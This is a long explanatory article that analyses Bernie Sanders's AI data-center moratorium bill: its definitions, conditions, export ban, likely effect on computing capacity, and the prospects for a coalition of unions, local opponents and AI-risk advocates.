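# Can Bernie Sanders Unite Unions and AI-Risk Advocates Behind an AI Pause?

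## How Sanders came to call for a halt, October 2025 to March 2026

Bernie Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats. On March 25, 2026, he proposed that the United States stop building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) until Congress passes laws to regulate the technology. He cited lost jobs, inequality, children who confide in chatbots, and the possibility that humans could lose control of AI. Different groups were already campaigning on each of these issues. Among them were two unlikely partners: labor unions, which worry about what employers will do with AI, and people who worry that AI itself could kill everyone. Whether Sanders can unite them behind a single demand depends partly on what the demand is, because "halting AI" can mean several things.

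### What a halt would stop

A data center is a building or campus full of computers. AI companies need data centers to train a model, which means running a vast number of calculations over a body of data, and then to run the finished model for users. Sanders said in a Senate speech that training the most advanced models would soon take an octillion calculations, a 1 followed by 27 zeros (Congressional Record, 2026). With more data centers, a company can train more capable models and serve more people. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to San José Spotlight, which cites NPR.

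A data-center moratorium is a temporary ban on building or expanding data centers. Existing sites keep running, so a company could still train better models on the computers it already has, or build abroad. How much a moratorium slows AI therefore depends on how soon companies run short of computing power. An AI pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable AI systems, whatever computers a company owns. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans across most or all cognitive tasks, would permanently prohibit such systems but allow weaker ones.

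Sanders's March 2026 bill proposed a moratorium on data centers. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

### Who might want one

In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI published *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, which described a possible anti-AI movement that "could be a political juggernaut" and named four groups that might join it.

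Unions fear that employers will use AI to replace their members, or use the threat of replacement to hold down pay. Unions usually demand a say in how employers introduce the technology, and a share of the gains. The largest US federation, the AFL-CIO, has 65 member unions and nearly 15 million workers. It includes building trades unions, whose members construct data centers, so a moratorium would take work away from some union members.

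AI-risk advocates are people and groups who worry mainly that advanced AI could escape human control and cause catastrophe or extinction. They usually ask for an AI pause, a ban on superintelligence, or safety rules that companies must meet before building stronger systems.

Local opponents of data centers object to higher electric bills, heavy water use and the loss of land, and they typically want their town or state to reject the project. WIRED reported that by March 2026, dozens of cities and counties had introduced moratoriums and lawmakers in at least a dozen states had introduced statewide ones.

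Child-safety campaigners worry that chatbots will show teenagers inappropriate content and worsen their mental health. They want limits on what companies may offer to minors. A Florida bill backed by Republican governor Ron DeSantis, for example, would have required parental consent for minors to use AI chatbots. It passed the state Senate but died in the House.

### The estimate of 97 million jobs

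Sanders started with the unions' concern about jobs. He is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). On October 6, 2025, he released a report by the committee's minority staff, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. It estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years, including 47% of truck drivers' jobs, 64% of accountants' jobs, and 89% of fast food and counter workers' jobs.

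The staff based these numbers on ratings from ChatGPT. The federal government's catalogue of occupations has detailed task lists for 774 of them, with 15,638 tasks in all. The staff asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to classify each task as impossible to automate within ten years, possible to automate with a human in the loop, partly automatable, or fully automatable. Automation included robots and other machines as well as chatbots. The staff then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. They converted that score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023. For fast-food and counter workers, 89% came to 3,310,372 jobs, which implies a workforce of about 3.7 million. The total across all occupations was 97 million jobs.

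The estimate is mostly arithmetic, so it can only be as good as GPT-4.1's guesses about the next decade and the rule that turned those guesses into lost jobs. The rule is the weaker of the two. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, found this step hard to follow, but took the staff to be assuming that if machines could do 60 to 70% of a job's tasks, then 60 to 70% of the workers would go. Employers do not have to respond that way. An accountant whose software does the bookkeeping may take on more clients, or the firm may lay off half its staff, and there is no way to tell which from a list of tasks. Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, similarly complained that the model barely accounts for what adopting the technology costs a firm or how firms reassign work afterwards.

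Rinehart also argued that 100 million losses would be a fifth or less of the 480 to 720 million job separations the economy goes through in a decade anyway. That is a poor comparison, because people who leave a job in ordinary times mostly find another, and Sanders fears that they would no longer be able to. The 97 million figure is also well over half of the 170 million workers Rinehart counts in the US economy.

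The staff based their rating scheme on a 2023 study, led by a team at OpenAI, that scored occupations by their "exposure" to AI. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) explains that a task counted as exposed in that study if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. That definition measures time saved, whereas the staff asked about automation over ten years and then counted jobs.

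The choice of model can also matter a great deal. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the same tasks and the OpenAI team's scoring rules. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57%. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used different scoring rules with three newer models, whose scores correlated at about 0.97. So a careful rubric can make models consistent, although models can agree and still be wrong about the labor market. Neither paper tested the staff's rubric. The staff used only one model, so their result doesn't show what another would have given.

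The staff acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result "one potential future" in which corporations push hard to replace workers. It is best read as a scenario, but Sanders gave it more weight. On the day of release, he wrote in a Fox News op-ed, *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, that the figure "may be an underestimate", and by February he was calling the report "well-researched" on the Senate floor. In the same speech he cited better evidence, a Stanford study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. The study covers far fewer people, but it concerns jobs that have already been lost.

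Some of the sharpest criticism came from the labor left, meaning the union activists and left-wing writers who see AI chiefly as a tool employers use to cut jobs, lower pay and monitor workers. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, written for the newsletter of a podcast critical of AI hype, Muldowney (2025) objected that the staff had consulted a chatbot and quoted AI executives but had not interviewed any workers whose jobs were at risk. Muldowney liked most of the remedies, which included a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on large corporations, profit-sharing and a doubling of union membership, but no moratorium.

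### How extinction entered the argument

Sanders had heard warnings about losing control of AI before the jobs report came out. In Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI 'Doomsday Scenario' That Worries Top Experts*, an interview published no later than August 2025, he said he had spoken that day to a leading expert who feared that humans would be unable to control the technology. "It may be able to control us," Sanders said. But he presented this as other people's worry and said the most important issue was whether workers would benefit. The October op-ed didn't mention loss of control. On November 18 he shared a stage at Georgetown University with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks and the best-known scientist to warn about AI. Even there, Sanders said the fundamental issue was "who controls it and who benefits from it," according to Georgetown's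 McCourt School of Public Policy.

Two weeks later, Sanders wrote more about the subject in a Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, published on December 2. He listed questions for Congress, the last of which was "Is AI an existential threat to human control of the planet?" He wrote that Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. Sanders promised recommendations but did not yet call for a halt. Muldowney, whose piece appeared three days later, attacked both the op-ed and the jobs report, and wished Sanders would stop taking cues from "AI Doomers like Hinton". Some of the labor left disliked the extinction argument before Sanders had attached it to any policy.

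The policy came from environmentalists. On December 8 the advocacy group Food & Water Watch sent Congress a letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), asking for a national moratorium on approving and building data centers until adequate regulations are in place. More than 230 groups signed it, according to Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). They included Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, and many state and local climate, river and anti-pipeline groups, but no major union or major AI-risk organization. The groups warned that if the number of data centers tripled in five years, they would use as much electricity as about 30 million households. They also objected to water use, fossil fuels and electricity rates that had risen 21.3% between 2021 and 2024. They listed job losses last among the harms and did not mention loss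 of control over AI.

Eight days later, on December 16, Sanders endorsed a national moratorium in a video. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. Food & Water Watch has advised his office on the proposal, but he gave his own reasons for it. Davidson noticed that he said nothing about climate. In the detailed account by the progressive news site Common Dreams, he talked about billionaires who want to replace workers and about children who get their emotional support from AI. That account includes no warning about machines escaping control. Sanders defended a measure designed for the environmental movement mostly on labor's grounds. He also presented it as a first step, saying he would push for the moratorium "for a start", as quoted by Converge Digest.

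On December 28 he told CNN that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous a concept as some have thought it was" (The Washington Times, 2025). The remark was still an aside in an interview mostly about work and income.

The change came in February 2026, when Sanders spent several days in California meeting technology executives and, in Berkeley, researchers who study the risk of losing control of AI. On February 20 he spoke at Stanford University with Representative Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat whose district covers part of Silicon Valley. In *'Slow this thing down'*, Gambino quotes him as wanting a moratorium to "slow down the revolution and protect workers". Khanna shared much of his alarm about billionaires but did not want a moratorium. He preferred to "steer" AI, with conditions on data centers' energy and water use. The Stanford Daily's *Sanders, Khanna denounce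 role of AI in wealth inequality* (2026) reports discussion of jobs, mental health and deepfakes that same evening, but neither article mentions extinction.

On February 23, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office put out a statement welcoming a moratorium on building data centers that Denver's mayor had announced for the city. Sanders said the environment was not the only reason to want one. He said AI would probably eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and that some experts feared it could become smarter than humans and "escape human control — with potentially cataclysmic outcomes." Of his dated statements from these months, this is the earliest that gives loss of control as a reason to stop building data centers.

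He made the argument at length in the Senate on February 25. Jobs took up the largest part of the speech, but he also addressed the concerns of each of the other groups, including teenagers' use of AI for companionship and a Meta data center in Louisiana that will use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes. "I am deeply concerned about the existential threat posed by AI," he said, and he told senators that the researchers he met in California had compared the companies to people building a plane while flying it. He argued that the United States should not race China to be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet." Then he said that "for all of these reasons" he would soon introduce a bill to ban new AI data centers.

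Sanders called for the moratorium about ten weeks before he added the extinction argument. That order matters for any alliance because nobody had designed the measure with AI-risk advocates in mind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by the time the bill appeared, Sanders had also posted a video in which experts discussed how AI could lead to human extinction.

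## The data-center bill of March 25, 2026

Sanders announced the bill at a press conference with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive Democrat from New York. He said AI and robotics would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being, the environment and "even our very survival as human beings on this planet". He feared Congress was "totally unprepared" for changes already under way, according to PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*. He also talked about water, electricity demand and a deeper reliance on fossil fuels, though he had not mentioned climate when he argued for a moratorium in December.

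The event covered a wide range of complaints about the AI industry. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders also asked what happens to young people who befriend AI and grow lonelier, and worried about convincing fake images of politicians. He repeated a warning from leading scientists that machines smarter than people might soon act on their own, "beyond our control". Ocasio-Cortez said AI had been responsible for more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025.

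Sanders said he was targeting data centers to slow AI down and give Congress time to debate the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. His office called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). AI-risk advocates talk about an AI pause in the same way, though the bill itself would stop data-center construction.

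The Senate referred the bill, S. 4214, to its Commerce Committee the same day. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no further Senate action, though an identical House bill followed on June 24.

### Which buildings the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) counts a site as an AI data center if companies develop or run AI models there "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts, regardless of its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (the cabinet that holds the computers) or has liquid cooling. AI chips use a lot of power in a small space and run hot, so high-power racks and liquid cooling are reasonable signs of AI hardware. Neighboring buildings under common ownership count as one site, so a company could not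 stay under the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt halls.

Three invented sites show how the definition works.

| Site | Maximum power | Power per rack | Cooling | AI at scale? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus that trains AI models | 300 MW | 120 kW | Liquid | Yes | Yes, by use and by hardware |
| Bank's payment-processing center | 25 MW | 25 kW | Air | No | Yes, by hardware |
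| Video-streaming center | 60 MW | 8 kW | Air | No | No |

The bank could not expand its data center even if it ran no AI, but the streaming company could expand its own, which draws more than twice as much power. The streaming company would lose that option if it started running something like a popular chatbot there.

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objected to this breadth in her Asterisk essay *Pausing isn't policy*. She pointed out that ordinary business and cloud-computing centers can have the same features, and that AI made up only about a quarter of data-center work in 2025. She is right that the bill would cover more than its title indicates. But a hardware test is practical, because an inspector can measure a building's power supply and see its cooling pipes much more easily than find out what software a company runs inside.

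Construction or upgrading of any site that meets the definition "may not commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop half-finished projects as well as planned ones. The ban on upgrading could matter as much, but the bill doesn't define "upgrading". Because the bill counts server racks as part of a data center, replacing old chips with faster ones might be illegal. If it isn't, companies could keep adding computing power inside their existing buildings.

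### What Congress would have to pass first

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws that meet eight conditions.

One condition would require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten privacy, civil rights, the health of working families or "the future of humanity". This is the part that would appeal to AI-risk advocates, since a regulator could refuse to approve a dangerous model. But a system could escape human control during training or internal use, before anyone has applied for approval. The bill never mentions children, though child-safety campaigners could hope that the same review would keep harmful chatbots off the market.

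To meet the bill's two conditions for workers, Congress would have to adopt policies "to prevent job displacement" due to AI and make sure that AI companies share their wealth with the public. That is a tougher standard than unions usually demand, because a union that bargains over how an employer introduces AI generally accepts that the employer will introduce it. The bill does not specify how Congress should do this, and it contains neither the robot tax nor the 32-hour week from Sanders's committee staff's jobs report.

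The other five would apply to data centers built or upgraded after the moratorium. Four address the concerns of local opponents and environmentalists: a data center must not raise consumers' electricity bills, must not worsen climate change or harm the environment, must have the consent of affected communities, and must not receive government subsidies. The fifth, for the building trades, would require the data centers to create union jobs, with prevailing wages (the going rate for a trade in the area), registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements (contracts that set union pay and conditions for a construction project before work starts).

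The building trades would have to wait for those guarantees. During the moratorium, their members would lose work, including on sites where they had already started, and the better-protected jobs would not appear until Congress passed a long list of unrelated laws.

Passing all of those laws would not end the moratorium unless one of them also included a provision expressly ending it. Congress, not an agency or a judge, would therefore decide when the conditions had been met. Because no Congress can bind a later one, a future majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. Until Congress ended it, the halt would continue. It is hard to imagine any law that could "ensure" that AI displaces nobody, so a moratorium that Sanders described as temporary could last for many years.

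### What the bill leaves alone

Sanders opened the bill with a long set of findings, many of them familiar to readers who worry about extinction. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. He also quoted a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" backed by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. The bill would enact neither the pause in training nor the prohibition, and it doesn't limit what a company may train on the chips it already has.

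A moratorium passed now would leave Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, running in Memphis. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's computing power, estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly a quadrillion calculations per second. At 40% of its theoretical speed, a fairly typical assumption, Colossus 2 could do an octillion calculations in about 20 days. Sanders told the Senate that the most advanced models would soon need that many.

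The reporting rules have a similar gap. Every quarter, the Secretary of Energy would have to publish each AI data center's water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, number of jobs and financing. Neighbors and union organizers would learn a lot from these reports, but people worried about losing control of AI would learn very little, because the Secretary would not have to report how many AI chips a site holds or what models a company is training there.

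The bill also sets no fines or prison terms for violating the moratorium. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites, and make future permits depend on compliance. The threat of losing future permits would be serious for a company that plans to keep building for decades. The government could presumably also ask a court to stop the work, but the bill doesn't set out how. If Sanders had expected the bill to become law soon, he would probably have needed stronger enforcement provisions.

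### Would stopping construction slow AI?

Some of the bill's strongest opponents were also the most confident that it would work. Koopman and Frazier (2026), in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers*, opposed it on the grounds that "Pausing data centers is pausing AI." Some AI-risk advocates, who might have welcomed a pause, expected it to have much less effect. They argued in March, before Sanders had published the text, that companies would keep running their existing data centers and redirect their construction money to research, or to power supplies for when construction resumed. On this view, a year's halt might delay the most advanced models by only months.

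Construction figures give a rough idea of what is at stake. At the end of 2025, the real-estate company JLL counted 39 gigawatts (39,000 megawatts) of data-center capacity in operation in North America and more than 35 gigawatts under construction, according to CommercialSearch's *Data Center Expansions Push the Sector Into New Territory*. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

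If the bill had become law on the day Sanders introduced it, North America would have had 39 gigawatts of data-center capacity by September 2027, 53% of the 74 gigawatts it would have had without the moratorium. This assumes that builders would otherwise have finished everything under way within 18 months.

The loss for AI would be proportionally larger, because AI probably accounts for a larger share of the new capacity than of the old. If AI used a quarter of the capacity in operation, in line with Purser's figure, it had about 10 gigawatts. If half of the new capacity was for AI, it would have had about 27 gigawatts by September 2027 without the moratorium. The moratorium would have held it to 10 gigawatts, a little over a third of that.

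These numbers are crude. A quarter of the work may not correspond to a quarter of the electricity, the 50% share is a guess, and JLL's count includes sites outside the United States. Some projects would have been late anyway. Axios reported that up to half of the world's data-center projects due in 2026 could face delays, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment.

The stakes of a halt have risen since March. By the middle of 2026, JLL counted 66 gigawatts under construction, 95% of it already committed to a user (Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations*). Completing it would more than double existing capacity, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Demand Doubles as Frontier Markets Surge* (2026), so a halt at that point would have left North America with less than half the capacity it was on course to have.

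Counts differ widely, however. CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2026* (2026) found only about 7.5 gigawatts under construction in the eight main markets. JLL put 77% of construction in newer markets such as West Texas and Ohio, which explains much of the difference. But that still leaves about 15 gigawatts in the established markets, twice CBRE's figure.

It is harder to say how much a shortage of computing power would slow AI. Frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, could take a bigger share of the existing supply, because most AI computing power probably goes to other things, according to Epoch AI. A frontier company that uses 5% of the total, for example, could double its computing power without new buildings by outbidding other users until it had 10%. It could double again to 20%, and then to 40%, though by then it would be paying enormous prices to push nearly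 everyone else out.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If the imaginary company wanted to grow at that pace, one doubling would let it do so for seven months, and all three doublings for 21. Better training methods would extend that time.

The skeptics were probably right about a short halt. Companies would lose almost nothing in the first months, because a data center due to open next year would not have been usable this year anyway. But the skeptics had in mind a halt of about a year, and the bill's halt has no end date. After two or three years, companies would have used up most of the easy ways to get more out of existing data centers.

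A strict reading of "upgrading" would bring that point closer. The record for power at a single AI data center has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and the record for computing capacity 3.3-fold. The leading sites therefore get roughly 1.4 times as much computing from each watt every year, mainly because they install better chips. If the moratorium stopped companies from replacing old chips in existing buildings, they would lose that improvement too.

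A slowdown could also backfire. Some AI-risk advocates worried that companies would save up money and ideas during a halt, then use them all at once when construction resumed, making AI's abilities jump before anyone had learned to control them. Companies that had fallen behind would have time to catch up with the leaders. The extra time reduces the danger only if researchers and regulators use it well. Sanders wrote in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, that the halt would give time to make sure AI is "safe and effective", but the bill would not fund any safety research.

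### Building abroad, and China

If companies could not build data centers in the United States, they might build them elsewhere. Understanding AI pointed out that OpenAI had announced a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates in July 2025. Purser gave the example of Singapore, which paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022 over energy and land use. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to nearby Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She expected the same to happen in the United States, which would also lose the influence that comes from hosting the data centers.

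But Singapore could not stop its neighbors from buying chips. The United States has much more control over the supply, and Sanders tried to use that control. From the day the bill became law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale. The ban would apply to any country without laws comparable to those Congress would have to pass before ending the moratorium, and would also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another. It has no expiry date, so it would outlast the moratorium.

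Probably no country has comparable laws, since they would have to cover job displacement, local consent and union labor as well as safety. The ban would therefore apply at first to Britain and Japan as well as China. It would also apply to an American company that wanted chips for its own data center in the Emirates. But there may be a loophole, because factories in Taiwan make many of the most advanced chips, and the bill does not specify whether the ban covers chips shipped directly from there to a third country.

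Most of the objections in Washington were about China. Democratic Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). In his findings, Sanders had quoted the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown, but both had said they would support one if other countries slowed down too. The bill would cut off China's supply of American hardware but would not require China to stop building.

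How much that matters depends on how far behind China is. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If the Huawei site doubled its capacity every seven months, as the world record for capacity recently has, and Colossus 2 did not grow, the Huawei site would need almost four doublings, or about 27 months, to catch up. Huawei might be slower, because it would have to make all the extra chips without American hardware.

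Comparing two sites cannot show which country would have the better AI. But it suggests that a one-year halt would not give China the lead in computing power, though one that lasted until Congress had met all eight conditions might.

Purser had a different worry about the export ban. She argued that American control over chips is valuable but shrinking, and that strict controls encourage China to develop its own. She would rather use that influence to promote AI safety than to persuade other countries to adopt American labor and environmental rules. In the comments at Asterisk, a reader who had just revised a book on the subject replied that China was already trying as hard as it could to catch up on chips, and that experts thought it was still years away. The reader wrote that, with the export ban, the bill was "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser partly agreed,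 writing that the bill would "at least marginally" slow AI development if it had any chance of passing.

### One bill for several causes

Purser mainly objected that Sanders had tried to address too many problems in one bill. She called it "a progressive policy grab bag" and argued that tying safety to electricity costs and job losses made Congress less likely to fix any of them. She wanted separate measures, including a government institute with the power to test the most advanced models, protection for whistleblowers, and better unemployment insurance.

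She also noted that Sanders's February statement on Denver's moratorium had put electricity and the environment first and AI safety last. The same reader objected that this was out of date, because the March announcement began with "the safety of humanity". Both had a point, since Sanders had moved safety to the front of his case by March, but only one of the bill's eight conditions is about the safety of AI itself. The reader also quoted a description of the export ban that put existential risks first among the dangers other countries must guard against. That wording does not appear in the bill, which refers back to the same eight conditions.

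The AI-risk advocates who opposed the moratorium objected more to its other supporters than to how the bill was drafted. Many opponents of data centers object to their water use, an argument these advocates thought was wrong. They feared that if Sanders led the campaign, Republicans and technology investors would see AI safety as another left-wing environmental cause and resist more useful rules later. They preferred an international treaty against superintelligence, with inspectors to monitor the computing power in data centers. Some thought the bill could still do good if it made people take the idea of a pause seriously and then failed.

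Another reader at Asterisk defended the bundle because it might bring different people together. Someone drawn to the bill by anger over electricity prices might listen to a warning about losing control of AI if the same politician took both concerns seriously. The reader compared this to the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") campaign for more housing, which property developers, young renters and some socialists support even though many of them dislike each other. But those groups all want homes built, whereas the moratorium would put some union members out of work and give AI-risk advocates a slowdown that some of them doubted would be effective.

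## The April 6 argument that a coalition would be hard to build

Twelve days after Sanders announced the bill, Kai Williams argued in Understanding AI that the people who dislike the AI industry would struggle to unite behind it. Williams did not doubt that there were plenty of them. An NBC survey had found that 46% of Americans had a negative impression of AI and only 26% a positive one. The doubt was about whether they could work together, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

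1. The groups disagree about the threat. Some people fear that AI will kill everyone, while others think such warnings are part of the industry's own hype.
2. They want different remedies. AI-risk advocates want a pause, unions want protections in their contracts, and local opponents want to keep data centers out of their town.
3. Local opponents, who have had the most success, may stop campaigning once they win.
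4. A united movement is therefore doubtful, and the industry will more likely continue its "relentless growth".

Williams acknowledged considerable evidence that a coalition was possible. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had endorsed a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Some local opponents of data centers also worried about where AI was heading. Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said the moratorium's backers were getting at "the real concern people have". Williams thought the moratorium "could provide a rallying point for diverse anti-AI forces", because it would give local opponents an immediate halt and everyone else leverage over the laws needed to end it. But the moratorium was unlikely to pass soon while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and one superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put its chances at "less than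 zero".

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds Williams's reporting and publishes Transformer, a newsletter that Williams cited on AI-risk advocates' preference for persuading insiders. Williams disclosed both facts in a footnote and wrote that the center had no editorial influence. A bigger weakness is the introduction's closing claim that almost half of Americans wish the industry would slow down. The NBC figure doesn't show that, since people can dislike AI without wanting its development slowed.

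### Opposing a project for different reasons

Howell Township, in southern Michigan, has about 8,000 residents. Hundreds of people came to its planning commission meeting on September 23, 2025. The vice chair told them, "Normally we have like three people at our meetings." A developer wanted to rezone about 1,000 acres of farmland for a data center, reportedly backed by Meta. Officials had estimated the data center could generate $20 million to $30 million a year in taxes, according to ClickOnDetroit (2025). That is $2,500 to $3,750 per resident, though the township might not have kept all of it.

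More than a hundred people spoke against the plan. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, and others talked about electricity bills or the loss of the area's rural character. TV20 Detroit (2025) reported that the commission voted just after 2:30 a.m. to recommend against the rezoning. Dan Bonello, who helped organize the opposition, told a local newspaper that it included goths in baggy black pants and "grandmas with walkers".

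These people did not have to agree on what was wrong with the data center, because they all wanted the same vote. This has also happened across party lines. An earlier report by the tracking project Data Center Watch, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents on the left often cite the environment, while those on the right often cite tax breaks. Caltech researchers list local moratoriums in heavily Democratic places like DeKalb County, Georgia, and heavily Republican ones like Starke County, Indiana.

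The first premise supports the argument less than it seems to, because groups can back one measure for different reasons, even incompatible ones. Disagreement about the threat becomes a problem when one group thinks that being associated with another will damage its own cause. Williams found some evidence of that. Brian Merchant, who writes the labor-focused technology newsletter Blood in the Machine, said Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". A programmer worried about extinction complained about "generic lefty anti-big-tech" speeches at a joint march in London.

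### Is the water problem exaggerated?

The clearest factual disagreement is about water. It is the most common reason for local opposition and came up in more than 40% of contested projects, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Williams sided with the AI-risk advocates who think the issue is "greatly exaggerated", and wrote that data centers use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure.

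National figures support this. The best-known version of the argument is Andy Masley's *The AI water issue is fake*. Masley heads an organization in Washington that is part of effective altruism, a movement to which many AI-risk advocates belong. *The AI water issue is fake* estimates that US data centers consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the 132 billion gallons the country consumes daily. Willison quotes the passage in a blog post of the same title.

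Other estimates differ, mostly because some people count the water that power plants use to generate a data center's electricity. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), which favors local moratoriums, gives 17 to 19 billion gallons a year for the data centers themselves and 211 billion for their electricity in 2023. Even combined, these are less than half a percent of national consumption. Some critics have also made bad mistakes. The journalist Karen Hao acknowledged that her book *Empire of AI* had apparently overstated the relative water demand of a proposed data center in Chile by a factor of 1,000, as Undark (2025) reported.

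But water is supplied locally, and a town's utility has to build pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day of the year, when many data centers evaporate water to keep cool. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data center's water use on its busiest day is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. For homes and other ordinary users, the ratio is between 1.5 and 2.5, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026).

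The same paper describes a Microsoft facility in Wisconsin that would use only 23,000 gallons on an average day, well below the 100,000 gallons or more that a golf course can use. But Microsoft asked for up to 700,000 gallons on a peak day. The last national survey of spare capacity, in 2006, found that water systems serving 3,301 to 10,000 people could treat an average of 680,000 more gallons a day than they needed at their peak, so a single request like Microsoft's would take all of their spare capacity. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water."

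Han and colleagues project that US data centers will need 697 million to 1.45 billion gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if they don't become more efficient. New York City's average supply is about 1 billion gallons a day. If the industry cuts its water use per unit of computing energy by 10% a year, the projected need falls to between 227 million and 604 million gallons a day.

Williams was therefore right about the country as a whole, but too quick to dismiss the complaint about water in particular towns. Fengqi You, a Cornell professor of energy systems engineering, said in an article republished by Undark that water was "not a nationwide crisis", but that AI data centers would be "a big problem" in places already short of it. According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of new data-center construction since 2022 has been in such places. Residents often can't check whether their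 town is one of them, because companies use nondisclosure agreements to hide even basic details of a project.

An AI-risk advocate could accept all of this and still support a town that lacks the water capacity for a data center. The dispute over water shouldn't prevent an alliance if campaigners talk about local supplies and drop the claim that AI is draining the country's water. But a developer who switches to air cooling to satisfy the neighbors may put more strain on the grid, since companies' own disclosures suggest that water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones.

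### What each group was asking for

The second premise, about remedies, is harder to rebut. Williams's evidence on AI-risk advocates came from "Stop the AI Race", a protest in San Francisco on March 21, four days before Sanders announced the bill. About 200 people marched, compared with about 25 at earlier US protests about AI safety. The event page of the organizers, Stop The AI Race, lists 189 attendees, while *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), a local television report, mentions only "dozens" outside Anthropic. Some speakers talked about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves, but most of the people Williams spoke to were mainly afraid of AI taking over the world.

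The protesters wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause development of the most advanced AI if every other company did the same. They did not ask for a data-center moratorium or any other law. In September 2025, the lead organizer, Michaël Trazzi, and another protester, Denys Sheremet, had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office to demand a similar promise. They stopped after two and a half weeks for health reasons, without getting it. Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined. He answered, "I think so."

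Trazzi counted that as a success and credited support from Google's employees. The March protest was meant to win over Anthropic's staff too. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," Trazzi told Williams. We therefore can't infer from the turnout how many people AI-risk advocates could attract if they tried to build a mass movement. Williams was still right that their numbers were small, since a zoning dispute in a township of 8,000 had drawn hundreds. In a later post, Trazzi announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to enforce a pause within the city, which is closer to how data center opponents work.

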